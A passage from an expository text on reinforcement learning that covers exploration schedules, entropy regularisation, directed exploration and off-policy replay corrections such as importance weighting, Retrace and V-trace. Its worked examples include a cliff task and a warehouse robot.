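At ε = 0.1 the agent benefits from its occasional accidents, because they take it to a branch that is now worth 0.9 and that it never reaches at ε = 0. All the lower rates do at least as well as 0.25, as the theorem guarantees, but the agent would have to relearn to get the full value of 1.

The guarantee can fail altogether for continuous actions such as motor torques, where an agent usually explores by adding Gaussian noise to its chosen action. Shani and colleagues describe a one-step problem in which the reward peaks at actions −1 and +1 and dips at 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best action to aim for is 0, because the noise often carries the agent towards one of the peaks. The expected reward is then about 0.23. Without noise, aiming for 0 earns less than 0.21, while aiming for either peak would earn about 0.29.

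An ε-greedy agent executes its chosen action most of the time, so that action has to be good in itself, whereas an agent with Gaussian noise almost never executes exactly the action it aimed for. For example, a drone may have to pass a post with a gap on either side. If its steering noise is wide compared with the distance between the gaps, aiming at the post may be the best it can do, but it will then hit the post every time once the noise is turned off. A designer who trains with action noise should therefore test the policy without noise in a simulator before running it on a physical machine.

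### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

The 2019 experiments changed only the update rules or the stored action in two standard algorithms, without retuning anything else. For Atari video games, the baseline was DDQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. For simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, it was DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. The Atari agents were trained at ε = 0.01 and tested at ε = 0.001. The robots were trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 and tested without it. The robot scores are averages over 10 random seeds.

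| Task | Baseline | Expected | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite, training | 1191 | 794 | 1908 |
| Frostbite, test | 1720 | 1638 | 2686 |
| Riverraid, test | 9049 | 9491 | 12846 |
| Qbert, test | 15627 | 15780 | 16082 |
| Breakout, test | 402 | 390 | 392 |
| HalfCheetah, test | 2729 | 3147 | 4579 |
| Walker, test | 3031 | 3315 | 3501 |
| Hopper, training | 1864 | 1866 | 2566 |
| Hopper, test | 3099 | 3071 | 3037 |

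The Surrogate version beat the baseline in 20 of 22 comparisons, counting training and test scores separately across all five games and six robot tasks. It lost on the Breakout and Hopper tests, both by less than the reported margins of error. The Expected version lost four comparisons, on those same two tests and on Frostbite in both training and testing. Its training score on Frostbite was a third below the baseline, the only loss by either version that exceeded the margins of error.

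On Hopper, the Surrogate agent scored far higher than the baseline while the noise was on, but lost this advantage when the noise was turned off for testing. This is what one might expect from allowing for exploration. On most of the other tasks, however, the advantage remained in testing. One plausible reason is that an agent that survives longer sees more of the task. Shani and colleagues make this argument about the cliff, where an agent that keeps falling collects little new experience from further along.

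Allowing for exploration can't fully explain the Surrogate scores, because the Expected and Surrogate algorithms have the same best policy. If it did, both should have improved by similar amounts, but on Riverraid the Surrogate version gained 42% over the baseline and the Expected version gained 5%. At ε = 0.01, the Expected target differs from the Q-learning target by only 1% of the gap between the best action's value and the average action value, so large changes in score would be surprising. Learning from chosen actions in a neural network probably helps for reasons that the theory doesn't cover.

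Shani and colleagues also chose the five games because a wrong action can suddenly end the episode, and the method should help most in such games. They warn that the method can do worse in games that reward precise play. The Atari and MuJoCo results are scores, not counts of crashes or falls, so they are better evidence for the claim about online return than for any claim about harm.

Later work has also switched between the two kinds of target during training. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) starts with the maximum, as in Q-learning, and moves gradually to the on-policy target, mainly to address Q-learning's tendency to overestimate. In a small test problem with artificial noise, the early estimates were too high, which encouraged exploration, and they eventually settled at the values that Sarsa learned. Learning was slower when the true values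 were negative, because the estimates started at zero and the agent seldom picked actions it had already rated lower. A task where most of the feedback is penalties would have such negative values. The agent also knows least about where the penalties are during the early, optimistic phase, so starting with the maximum suits a simulator better than a machine that can break.

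## How should exploration be reduced over time?

An agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps falling or taking detours to avoid falls. Designers therefore usually reduce exploration as the agent's estimates improve. If they reduce it too quickly, the agent may never discover that an action it rejected early was better.

### The condition for convergence

Singh and colleagues gave the standard condition for a safe rate of decay, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE). It has two parts:

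1. The agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the agent takes its top-rated action with probability 1.

They proved that Sarsa then converges to the optimal values and that its behaviour converges to an optimal policy. The proof requires the estimates to be stored in a table, so it doesn't cover neural networks. It also requires rewards with finite variance, and step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as η = 1/n.

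Sarsa needs the second part because its target includes the agent's exploration. The reduction of 2.7 beside the cliff at ε = 0.1 shrinks to 0.27 at ε = 0.01, but it disappears only if ε falls to zero.

Q-learning needs only the first part and the same conditions on step sizes and rewards. It would learn the optimal values even if the agent acted uniformly at random forever, but the agent would then never use what it had learned. With a GLIE schedule, the agent's behaviour converges as well.

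### Two schedules at one state

Let n be the number of times the agent has visited a particular state. Singh and colleagues proved that ε = c/n is GLIE for any c between 0 and 1, and the same argument works for c = 1. The schedule ε = 1/n² falls to zero too fast. The expected number of exploratory choices over all visits to the state is finite (about 1.64), so with probability 1 the agent eventually stops exploring there.

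The table applies both schedules, and a fixed rate, to a cell beside the cliff. The figures follow from the definitions.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1/n | ε = 1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected exploratory choices in 1,000 visits | 100 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Expected falls from those choices | 25 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance that exploration never picks a given action | almost 0 | 15% | 64% |
| Expected exploratory choices in the next 9,000 visits | 900 | 2.3 | under 0.001 |

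The agent loses about 106 points per fall, which adds up to roughly 2,650 points at the fixed rate, 200 under 1/n and 44 under 1/n². But under 1/n², if the first trial of a good action happens to go badly, there is an 85% chance that the agent will never pick that action again through exploration, however long it runs.

Under 1/n the agent will eventually retry the action, but this can take a very long time. The chance that exploration has never picked a given action drops below 1% only after about 44 million visits. Half of the 7.5 exploratory choices also come in the first 24 visits, when the agent's estimates for later states are still poor and it learns least from a trial. A slower schedule such as 1/√n is also GLIE and gives about 62 exploratory choices and 15 falls in 1,000 visits.

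The proof counts visits to each state separately. If ε depends on the total number of steps instead, a state that the agent first reaches late in training gets hardly any exploration. *Investigation of Automated Design of Quantum Circuits for Imaginary Time Evolution Methods* (2026) reports this problem in an agent that assembles quantum circuits. Its ε decayed with total steps and fell too early, so the agent tried few new circuits later in training. The remedy was to make ε depend on the episode number and the step within the episode.

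### Decay to a floor

Most practical schedules stop at a small positive rate. *Reinforcement learning to design near-perfect acoustic absorbers* (2026) uses a common rule, which multiplies ε by a constant at each update until it reaches a minimum:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \max(\varepsilon_{\min},\ \varepsilon \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{decay}})$$

Starting from ε = 1 with a decay factor of 0.99, the rate reaches a floor of 0.05 after about 300 updates.

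A floor on ε violates the second GLIE condition, so Sarsa settles on the best policy for the floor rate. In the cliff example, the two routes have equal expected return at ε ≈ 0.0075, so an agent with a floor of 0.05 will keep taking the detour, while one with a floor of 0.005 will eventually switch to the route along the edge.

Recent comparisons differ on how fast ε should fall. In *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026), ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.05 over the first 90% to 99% of training, depending on the schedule. The schedule made no difference with 64 possible actions, but slower decay helped with 1,024. Even the fastest schedule was slow, so the results are little evidence about quick decay. *Optimizing Metachronal Paddling with Reinforcement Learning at Low Reynolds Number* (2025) compared schedules for a simulated swimmer with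 three paddles. Decaying rates produced faster swimming than fixed ones, and the slowest decay did best.

In contrast, *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) suggests that rapid decay helps, because agents earned more reward with inverse and sinusoidal schedules than with linear and logarithmic ones. However, results differed substantially between runs of the same schedule, and the paper concludes that the best choice depends heavily on the task. The number of actions is probably one reason, since an agent with 1,024 actions needs many more trials to sample each one than an agent with only a few.

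A starting exploration rate of 1 is reasonable only where accidents are harmless. At that rate, the warehouse robot would have a 25% chance of falling at each of the eight steps it takes beside the stairwell, and would get past the stairwell only about one time in ten. With a physical machine, a designer would have to start at a much lower rate or do the early training in a simulator.

### Entropy and temperature

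Instead of picking exploratory actions uniformly at random, many methods for continuous control reward the policy for its entropy, a measure of how spread out its action probabilities are:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With four actions, entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely, about 0.35 under an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1, and 0 if the agent always takes the same action.

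*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used method of this kind. An actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their values. The agent maximises reward plus α times entropy, where α is the temperature. On-policy methods often use entropy only as a regulariser, but soft actor-critic includes it in the return, so the agent is also rewarded for reaching states where it can act randomly later.

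If the policy can take any form, the best policy for a given set of estimates makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/α). In the earlier example, the estimates for a cell beside the cliff were −10 for right, −12 for up and for left, and −113 for down. At α = 1, the agent goes right 79% of the time, goes up or left about 11% of the time each, and has a negligible chance of stepping over the edge. An ε-greedy agent that departed from its top-rated action equally often would step over the edge 7% of the time. But this protection depends on the estimates, and before the agent has learned that down is bad, it may choose down as often as any other action.

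Soft actor-critic learns from off-policy data in a replay buffer, but its target samples the next action from the current stochastic policy, much as Sarsa's does. Its value estimates therefore reflect the harm its own randomness may cause in later steps, though the entropy bonus partly offsets this.

The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, α must also rise tenfold to leave the best policy unchanged. Haarnoja and colleagues avoid setting it by hand by requiring the policy's average entropy to be at least a target H̄. They adjust α by gradient descent on

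$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha \bar{\mathcal{H}}]$$

The average of −log π is the entropy, so the update is

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\,(\text{average entropy} - \bar{\mathcal{H}})$$

If the policy is less random than the target, α rises and randomness becomes more valuable. If it is more random, α falls.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a common default target entropy for continuous actions, which is the negative of the number of action dimensions. The target can be negative because entropy for continuous actions is calculated from probability densities, which can exceed 1. For a single motor command between −1 and 1, the target is −1, which corresponds to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

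A fixed entropy target keeps the agent exploring until training ends. The target applies to the average over states, so the policy can be precise in some states and more random in others, but it limits only randomness and doesn't account for harm. The textbook suggests a more conservative target or an added safety layer for safety-critical control. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) objects to holding the entropy of individual decisions near a preset value and proposes constraining the entropy of the whole trajectory.

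*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target entropy during training. For discrete actions, the target is 0.89σ log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions and σ falls from 1 to 0.1. With four actions, this is like lowering ε in ε-greedy exploration from about 0.66 to 0.03. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) keeps the entropy temperature at or above 0.018 for a simulated underwater robot that tracks pipelines, so the incentive to explore never disappears entirely.

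Haarnoja and colleagues also trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk without simulation. It learned to walk on flat ground in about 400 episodes, or two hours. They note that too many falls would eventually damage the robot, and limited this risk mainly by learning from little data. They also had to penalise steep pitch angles and extending the front legs under the body, which were the most common failures that required someone to reset the robot by hand.

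### Adapting the rate to learning progress

A schedule fixed in advance takes no account of how much the agent has learned. An earlier method by Tokic sets ε from the size of the agent's prediction errors, so that exploration falls as the errors shrink. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *ε-BMC*, start from the fact that the Expected Sarsa target is a weighted average:

$$\text{target} = (1-\varepsilon)\,G^Q + \varepsilon\,G^U$$

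The greedy model, G^Q, is the Q-learning target. The uniform model, G^U, values the next state as if the agent would pick its action uniformly at random. The agent treats ε as its degree of belief in the uniform model and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step. If the observed returns fit the greedy model better, ε falls. In the paper's experiments, this matched or beat the best fixed schedules found by tuning.

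However, the "observed return" in their main algorithm is itself partly an estimate, so an agent with consistent but wrong estimates could become confident too soon. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, raise a related objection to any exploration that depends on learning progress, because poor exploration can damage the policy, which then leads to more poor exploration. They count plain ε-greedy's independence from learning progress as an advantage. Small prediction errors also show only that the agent can predict its usual results, not that its next random action will be safe.

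### Undirected and directed exploration

Reducing ε changes how often the agent explores but not where. Its random moves usually cancel out, so it stays close to the path it already prefers. At ε = 0.1, the chance that random draws move the agent in one particular direction five times in a row is about one in 100 million. Dabney and colleagues found that in an open grid, even at ε = 0.5, the agent was very unlikely to leave a narrow band around its greedy path.

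One remedy is to repeat each random action for a random number of steps, which improved exploration in a wide range of tasks. But repetition is more dangerous near a hazard. In the cliff example, an agent one row above the edge can survive a single random step down, but falls if it repeats that step. Repetition therefore removes much of the safety margin that made Sarsa's detour worthwhile.

Directed exploration sends the agent towards actions whose values it is unsure of. The usual principle is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which treats an action as about as good as the evidence allows. One way to apply it is to add a bonus for states the agent has rarely visited. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in a large environment nearly every state has a visit count of zero, so the bonus no longer distinguishes between them. His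 method counts familiar features instead and adds the bonus to a version of Sarsa.

Another way is to train several value estimates and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, trained ten and chose the action with the highest upper confidence bound:

$$a = \arg\max_a\,[\,\text{mean}(s,a) + k \cdot \text{standard deviation}(s,a)\,]$$

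With k = 0.1, this method had the best score of four methods in 30 of 49 Atari games. In the five games with sparse rewards, where exploration should matter most, it scored best in only two, no better than the same ensemble choosing by majority vote. The score was the highest average over any 100 consecutive episodes, so it measures an agent's best performance and not its losses during training.

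Directed exploration reduces dangerous trials once the agent has enough evidence about a hazard. If all ten estimates for "down" are near −113, its upper bound is also near −113 and the agent avoids it, whereas an ε-greedy agent keeps choosing it at random.

Before the agent has that evidence, optimism can make it choose dangerous actions. Suppose the estimates for "down" average −40 with a standard deviation of 35, and every estimate for "right" is −10. At k = 1, the bound for "down" is −5, so the agent chooses to step over the edge. At k = 0.1, the bound is −36.5, so it doesn't. R-MAX, an older algorithm that Chen and colleagues describe, assumes that rarely visited states give the maximum reward. If an agent using it couldn't generalise between cells, it would try the drop from each of the 11 exposed cells. An ensemble can also show little uncertainty about a wrong estimate, if all its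 members make the same mistake about a place where none of them has data.

Pessimistic value estimates can make an agent explore too little. Soft actor-critic normally uses the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid overestimation. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) showed that this makes the agent avoid actions it knows little about. Its algorithm chooses exploratory actions using an upper bound on their value and keeps the lower bound to guard against overestimation. Avoiding unknown actions may prevent accidents, but it may also stop the agent from finding a safer route.

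In *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024) set the degree of optimism separately for the actor and critic, and found that the best setting depends on the task. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces optimism over time so that it guides early exploration without biasing the final policy. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent is also optimistic about harm, using a lower bound on cost when it explores.

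### When exploration should continue

Exploration shouldn't fall to zero if the environment may change. According to Singh and colleagues, decaying exploration lets behaviour become optimal but slows adaptation, while persistent exploration keeps the agent adaptable but prevents it from ever acting optimally.

Suppose the warehouse fits a barrier across the stairwell after the robot has made 1,000 visits to the junction where the routes divide. Under ε = 1/n, the median wait before the robot explores the stairwell route again is about 15,000 visits. If ε has a floor of 0.01, the median wait is under 300 visits. The step size must also have a floor, or the robot will hardly learn from the trial.

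The robot needs exploration mainly to detect improvements elsewhere. If its usual corridor becomes slippery, its falls there will lower its estimates even at ε = 0. A designer who cares more about harm than about missed improvements can therefore accept a lower minimum ε.

Raising ε again can be risky for a Sarsa agent because its value estimates lag behind the change, so it may still follow a route that was safe only at the earlier, lower rate. While ε is falling, the same lag makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

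A flat training curve can mean that decay was too fast or too slow. These checks help to tell the two apart, preferably in a simulator and over several runs:

| Check | Decay too fast | Decay too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Score with exploration off | poor, and different from run to run | good and steady, but far above the training score |
| More exploration for a while | the agent finds a better policy and keeps it | no lasting gain |
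| Number of trials per action | one or two for many actions, all early in training | many for actions whose estimates no longer change |
| Harmful events | recur on the agent's chosen route while alternatives remain untried | mostly follow random choices |
| Entropy | near zero while returns are still poor, a problem that also affects language models | high after the estimates have settled |

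## How can old data be reused without spoiling learning?

An agent can reduce harm by exploring less in each trial or by needing fewer trials. Reusing past experience from a replay buffer can reduce the number of trials needed, but the stored actions come from older policies, so the agent has to correct for the difference or accept some error. If it also updates its value estimates using other estimates, the errors can grow.

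According to Tosatto (2026) in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Data*, on-policy learning is unsafe as well as inefficient because the agent has to start from scratch in the real environment. Off-policy learning can avoid this, but it introduces instability.

### Data and computing time

*Improving Sample Efficiency in Off-policy and Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, 2022) defines an algorithm's sample efficiency by the smallest number of samples it needs to reach a given level of performance. Replay usually improves sample efficiency, but it doesn't always shorten training.

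Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual on-policy method for simulated robots, collects a batch of transitions with its current policy, makes a few passes over the batch and discards it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps its transitions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained both on seven simulated legged robots, with the same rewards and the same amount of new data per iteration. The figures below are calculated from their settings.

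| Per iteration | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| New transitions | 196,608 | 196,608 |
| Gradient updates | 20 | 200 |
| Average uses of each transition | 5 | about 8 |
| Transitions kept afterwards | none | up to 5 million, or about 25 iterations' worth |

Once adapted to thousands of parallel simulations, SAC matched PPO's return on the four-legged robots and exceeded it on the two-legged ones. It took longer because it made ten times as many updates, with larger networks and a smaller learning rate. Its results also varied more between runs.

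A full run of 800 iterations used about 157 million transitions, or 36 days of robot time at 0.02 seconds per step. Neither method could practically learn this way on one physical robot. Sabatini and colleagues instead suggest training SAC in simulation and then continuing on the robot, where it can reuse the little data it collects.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and SAC on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC generally needed fewer interactions, but PPO often reached a good policy in less time. Both differences appeared in a task that involves spinning an object with a finger. However, PPO ran 2,048 environments in parallel and SAC ran one, so the times partly reflect how people usually run these methods.

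Off-policy learning can also be faster. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *FlashSAC* that their version of SAC trained a humanoid robot to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes, compared with about three hours for PPO. Learning to climb stairs took about four hours, compared with nearly 20 for PPO. Their method makes only two updates per 1,024 new transitions, using large batches and a larger network. On simpler robots, it was only slightly better than PPO. The researchers were testing their own method in all these comparisons.

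Timings depend heavily on the implementation, as *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) warns. In its comparison, a version of SAC tuned for speed slightly outperformed PPO. In *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026), 10 million frames took about 400 seconds with PPO, 1,200 with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and 2,400 with SAC. Simulation took about 10 seconds of each total, so reducing the amount of simulation would have saved almost no time.

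PPO's waste of data matters little if a simulator can generate more with little time and computation. On a single physical machine, every extra transition takes time and may cause damage. Kim and colleagues also tested 40 tasks with a single simulated environment, and PPO did particularly badly on them.

### Reweighting old trajectories

Suppose an agent has trajectories from a behaviour policy b and needs to estimate the value of a target policy π. A plain average of the returns estimates the value of b. To estimate the value of π instead, the agent can give more weight to trajectories that π would produce more often than b would.

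The probability of a trajectory under π is the product, over its steps, of π(A_k | S_k) and the environment's probability of the next state. Under b, only the first of these factors changes. When the agent divides one product by the other, the environment's probabilities cancel:

$$\rho = \prod_{k=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(A_k \mid S_k)}{b(A_k \mid S_k)}$$

Each factor is the importance ratio for one step. The agent can compute the product without knowing how the environment works. The weighted return has the right average, because summing over all possible trajectories τ gives

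$$\mathbb{E}_b[\rho\, G] = \sum_\tau P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$$

This requires coverage, which the corridor-only records in the warehouse lacked.

Suppose the target policy is greedy and the behaviour policy is ε-greedy, with ε = 0.1 and four actions. The behaviour policy picks the top-rated action with probability 0.925, so the importance-sampling ratio for that action is 1/0.925, or about 1.08. For any other action the ratio is 0, since the target policy would never take it. Over ten steps, the chance that every action is the top-rated one is 0.925¹⁰, or about 46%. Those trajectories each get a weight of about 2.18, and the other 54% get a weight of zero. Over 50 steps, only about 2% of trajectories get a nonzero weight, and each of those weights is about 49.

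In the cliff example, the discarded trajectories include every one in which a random action took the agent over the edge. Weighting the data correctly for a greedy target therefore removes the harm done by exploration from the estimates, as the maximum in Q-learning's update does. A designer who wants the estimates to include that harm can make the current ε-greedy policy the target.

### How many samples remain useful

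A few large weights can dominate an average. The effective sample size measures roughly how many equally weighted samples would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four samples with equal weights have an effective size of 4. If the weights are 10, 1, 1 and 1, they sum to 13 and their squares sum to 103, so the effective size is 13²/103, or about 1.6.

In the ten-step example, 1,000 trajectories have an effective size of about 459, the number with nonzero weight. A modest change in ε can make the effective size even smaller. Suppose a buffer holds ten-step trajectories collected when ε was 0.3, and the target is now the ε-greedy policy with ε at 0.1. No weight is zero, but the weights vary so much that 1,000 trajectories have an effective size of only about 300.

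The problem is far worse for robots with many joints. Kim and colleagues, whose humanoid has 29 joints, consider importance weights impractical for such robots because the weights have extremely high variance. If a 29-joint robot explores with Gaussian noise in each joint, and learning shifts the average command for every joint by half a standard deviation of that noise, the effective sample size for a single time step is about 1/1,400 of the number of samples collected. With a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it is about 75%.

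Sutton and Barto distinguish two ways of averaging weighted returns. The ordinary estimate divides the weighted sum by the number of trajectories. It is correct on average, but after a single trajectory with a weight of 10, the estimate is ten times the observed return. The weighted estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead, so no return's share of the average can exceed one. Its bias shrinks as data accumulate, and its variance is usually much lower.

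Their example of what can go wrong has one state and two actions. "Left" ends the episode with a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise returns to the same state, while "right" ends the episode with no reward. The target policy always goes left, so its value is exactly 1. If the behaviour policy picks each action half the time, each extra step to the left doubles the trajectory's weight. This multiplies the squared weight by 4, while the trajectory's probability is multiplied by only 0.45. The contribution to the variance therefore grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, and the total is infinite. Ordinary estimates hadn't settled after millions of episodes, whereas the weighted estimate is exactly 1 after the first episode that ends with "left".

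Effective sample size can be high even when the data contain no trajectories of a kind that the target policy often produces, because the weights on the trajectories that are present may still be even. The average weight provides a partial check. It should be close to 1 when coverage is good, and an average far below 1 suggests that important trajectories are missing.

### Why replayed estimates can diverge

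One-step Q-learning can replay any transition without importance weights, because its update estimates the value of a particular action, whichever policy chose it. But Q-learning bootstraps, meaning that it updates its estimates using other estimates, and these can diverge when bootstrapping is combined with off-policy data and function approximation (a formula or neural network that shares parameters between states). Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad".

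van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it with a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. All rewards are zero, so both states are worth zero. The agent estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, with a single number w to learn. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself.

When the agent updates the first state, the target is γ × 2w and the current estimate is w. The change is

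$$\Delta w = \eta\,(2\gamma w - w) = \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

If γ is above 0.5, every such update moves w further from zero. When γ = 0.99, raising w to bring the first estimate closer to its target also raises the target by nearly twice as much. With η = 0.1 and a starting value of 1, w then reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates.

Updates to the second state shrink w, but only slightly. The target is 2γw and the estimate is 2w, so each update changes w by −4η(1 − γ)w. At γ = 0.99 this is −0.04ηw, compared with +0.98ηw for the first state, so the agent needs about 25 updates of the second state to offset one of the first. An on-policy agent makes enough of these updates automatically because it passes through the first state once and then stays in the second. If a replay buffer supplies both states equally often, the agent updates the second state too rarely and w diverges.

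Removing any one ingredient solves the problem here. If the estimates were stored in a table, raising the first would not change the second. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return of zero. With on-policy data, the second state would get enough updates.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar example with only one action in each state, which makes every importance ratio equal to 1. The divergence comes from how often the agent updates each state, so correcting for the choice of actions can't help. Murphy explains that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective, so their error isn't guaranteed to shrink. On-policy learning with linear approximation converges, but *Learning to Play* notes that on-policy training can also diverge.

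An agent can also get stuck with a wrong estimate even when its estimates don't diverge. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes cases in which the data often include a state but never the later state that its target depends on. The agent keeps updating its estimate for the first state towards a value that it never corrects. The warehouse robot could have this problem if its logs showed drivers turning towards the stairwell but never walking past it.

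Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often divergence occurs in practice by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They counted a run as "soft-diverging" if any estimate did.

| Change | Share of runs that soft-diverged |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
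| Double Q-learning, most network sizes | about 10% |
| Q-learning with one-step returns | 94% |
| Q-learning with ten-step returns | 21% |
| Q-learning, from uniform replay to the heaviest prioritisation | 52% to 77% |
| Double Q-learning, from uniform replay to the heaviest prioritisation | 2% to 23% |

(Prioritisation means replaying transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data further from what the policy would produce.)

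No run's value estimates grew without limit, though they often rose above a million before falling back to plausible values. Runs with unrealistic estimates usually scored poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 did reasonably well, probably because the actions were still in roughly the right order. In a game, a temporary error like this lowers the score. A physical robot that overestimates the value of an unfamiliar action by a factor of a thousand will try it, and may do damage before the estimate recovers.

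### Cutting the weights

Returns over several steps reduce bootstrapping, but then the later actions in the return come from the old policy. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, put the main corrections into one formula. The agent adds up the errors along a stored trajectory:

$$Q(S_0,A_0) \leftarrow Q(S_0,A_0) + \eta \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_t)\,\delta_t$$

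$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid S_{t+1})\,Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)$$

Each δ is the error in an Expected Sarsa update, and the coefficients c determine how much later errors count. If every c is 0, the update uses only one step.

The coefficients affect the speed and noise of learning more than the final estimates. Once the estimates are correct for π, each δ averages to zero whatever action the old policy took, and so does a weighted sum of these errors. Munos and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the right values from any behaviour policy if each c lies between 0 and the importance ratio. The proof assumes the estimates are stored in an exact table, so it doesn't rule out divergence with neural networks.

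The methods below differ in their choice of c. The figures are for four actions, with old data collected at ε = 0.3 and an ε-greedy target policy with ε = 0.1.

| Method | Coefficient c | Top-rated action | Any other action | Product after ten top-rated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | π/b | 1.19 | 0.33 | 5.9 |
| Q(σ) with σ = 0.5 | σπ/b + (1 − σ)π | 1.06 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Tree backup | π | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.46 |
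| Retrace | min(1, π/b) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Importance weighting uses the whole return, but its product of probability ratios can grow without limit. Tree backup never divides by the behaviour policy's probabilities, so its product can't grow and the agent doesn't need to know that policy. But it cuts returns short even on fresh data. If the target policy chose evenly among four actions, each step would multiply the weight by 0.25, and less than 0.1% of it would remain after five steps.

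Q(σ) lets the designer set σ anywhere from 0 (tree backup) to 1 (importance weighting) and change it from step to step. Its coefficient never exceeds the ratio, so it satisfies the condition in the proof, but its variance can still be high when σ is near 1.

Munos and colleagues proposed Retrace, which uses the full return on fresh data because its ratios are all 1. On old data it can shrink weights but never enlarge them. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) found that this limit removes a variance term that otherwise grows exponentially, and that Retrace cuts returns less than tree backup does. Cutting returns still slows the agent somewhat, because it bootstraps more. The agent also has to store the probability of each action when it collects the data.

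A simpler method sets c to a constant, which is safe only if the two policies are close. Munos and colleagues quote a condition that limits how large the constant can be. If the target policy is greedy and the data come from an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.74 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.067 at γ = 0.99.

Many recent agents use short returns without correction. Sabatini and colleagues' version of SAC uses five steps. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* cites evidence that this helps in deep reinforcement learning, although it has no theoretical basis. Leaving out the correction also affects safety. On the cliff, an uncorrected five-step return includes the agent's next four actions, exploratory or not, so Q-learning would count about four-fifths of the falls its random moves cause, which should be enough to move it away from the edge. But the return would reflect the exploration rate when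 the data was collected, so the agent would be too cautious if ε had since fallen and too bold if it had risen.

### V-trace

V-trace applies similar limits to state values. It suits systems in which many machines collect data using slightly outdated copies of a policy, as also happens in language-model training. It uses two limits on the ratios. One works like Retrace's and controls how far errors carry back along the trajectory. The other caps the ratio that multiplies each error. A state-value estimate needs that ratio because a state value, unlike an action value, doesn't specify the first action.

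The second limit changes the answer. With a limit of ρ̄, V-trace learns the value of a policy whose probabilities are proportional to

$$\min(\bar\rho\, b(a \mid s),\ \pi(a \mid s))$$

Suppose the warehouse robot's old policy took the stairwell route on 10% of trips and its new policy takes it on 90%. With ρ̄ = 1, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.1 for each route, so the agent learns the value of a policy that takes each route half the time. Raising ρ̄ to 9 removes this bias, but each stairwell trip can then count nine times. If the stairwell is dangerous, setting ρ̄ to 1 makes the new policy look safer than it is.

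### Target networks

A target network is a copy of the value network that changes slowly or only occasionally. The agent computes its targets from the copy, so an update to the value network doesn't immediately shift them. Van Hasselt and colleagues refreshed the copy every 2,500 steps. Sabatini and colleagues moved theirs 0.3% of the way towards the current network at each update, so it took about 230 updates for half of any change to reach the targets.

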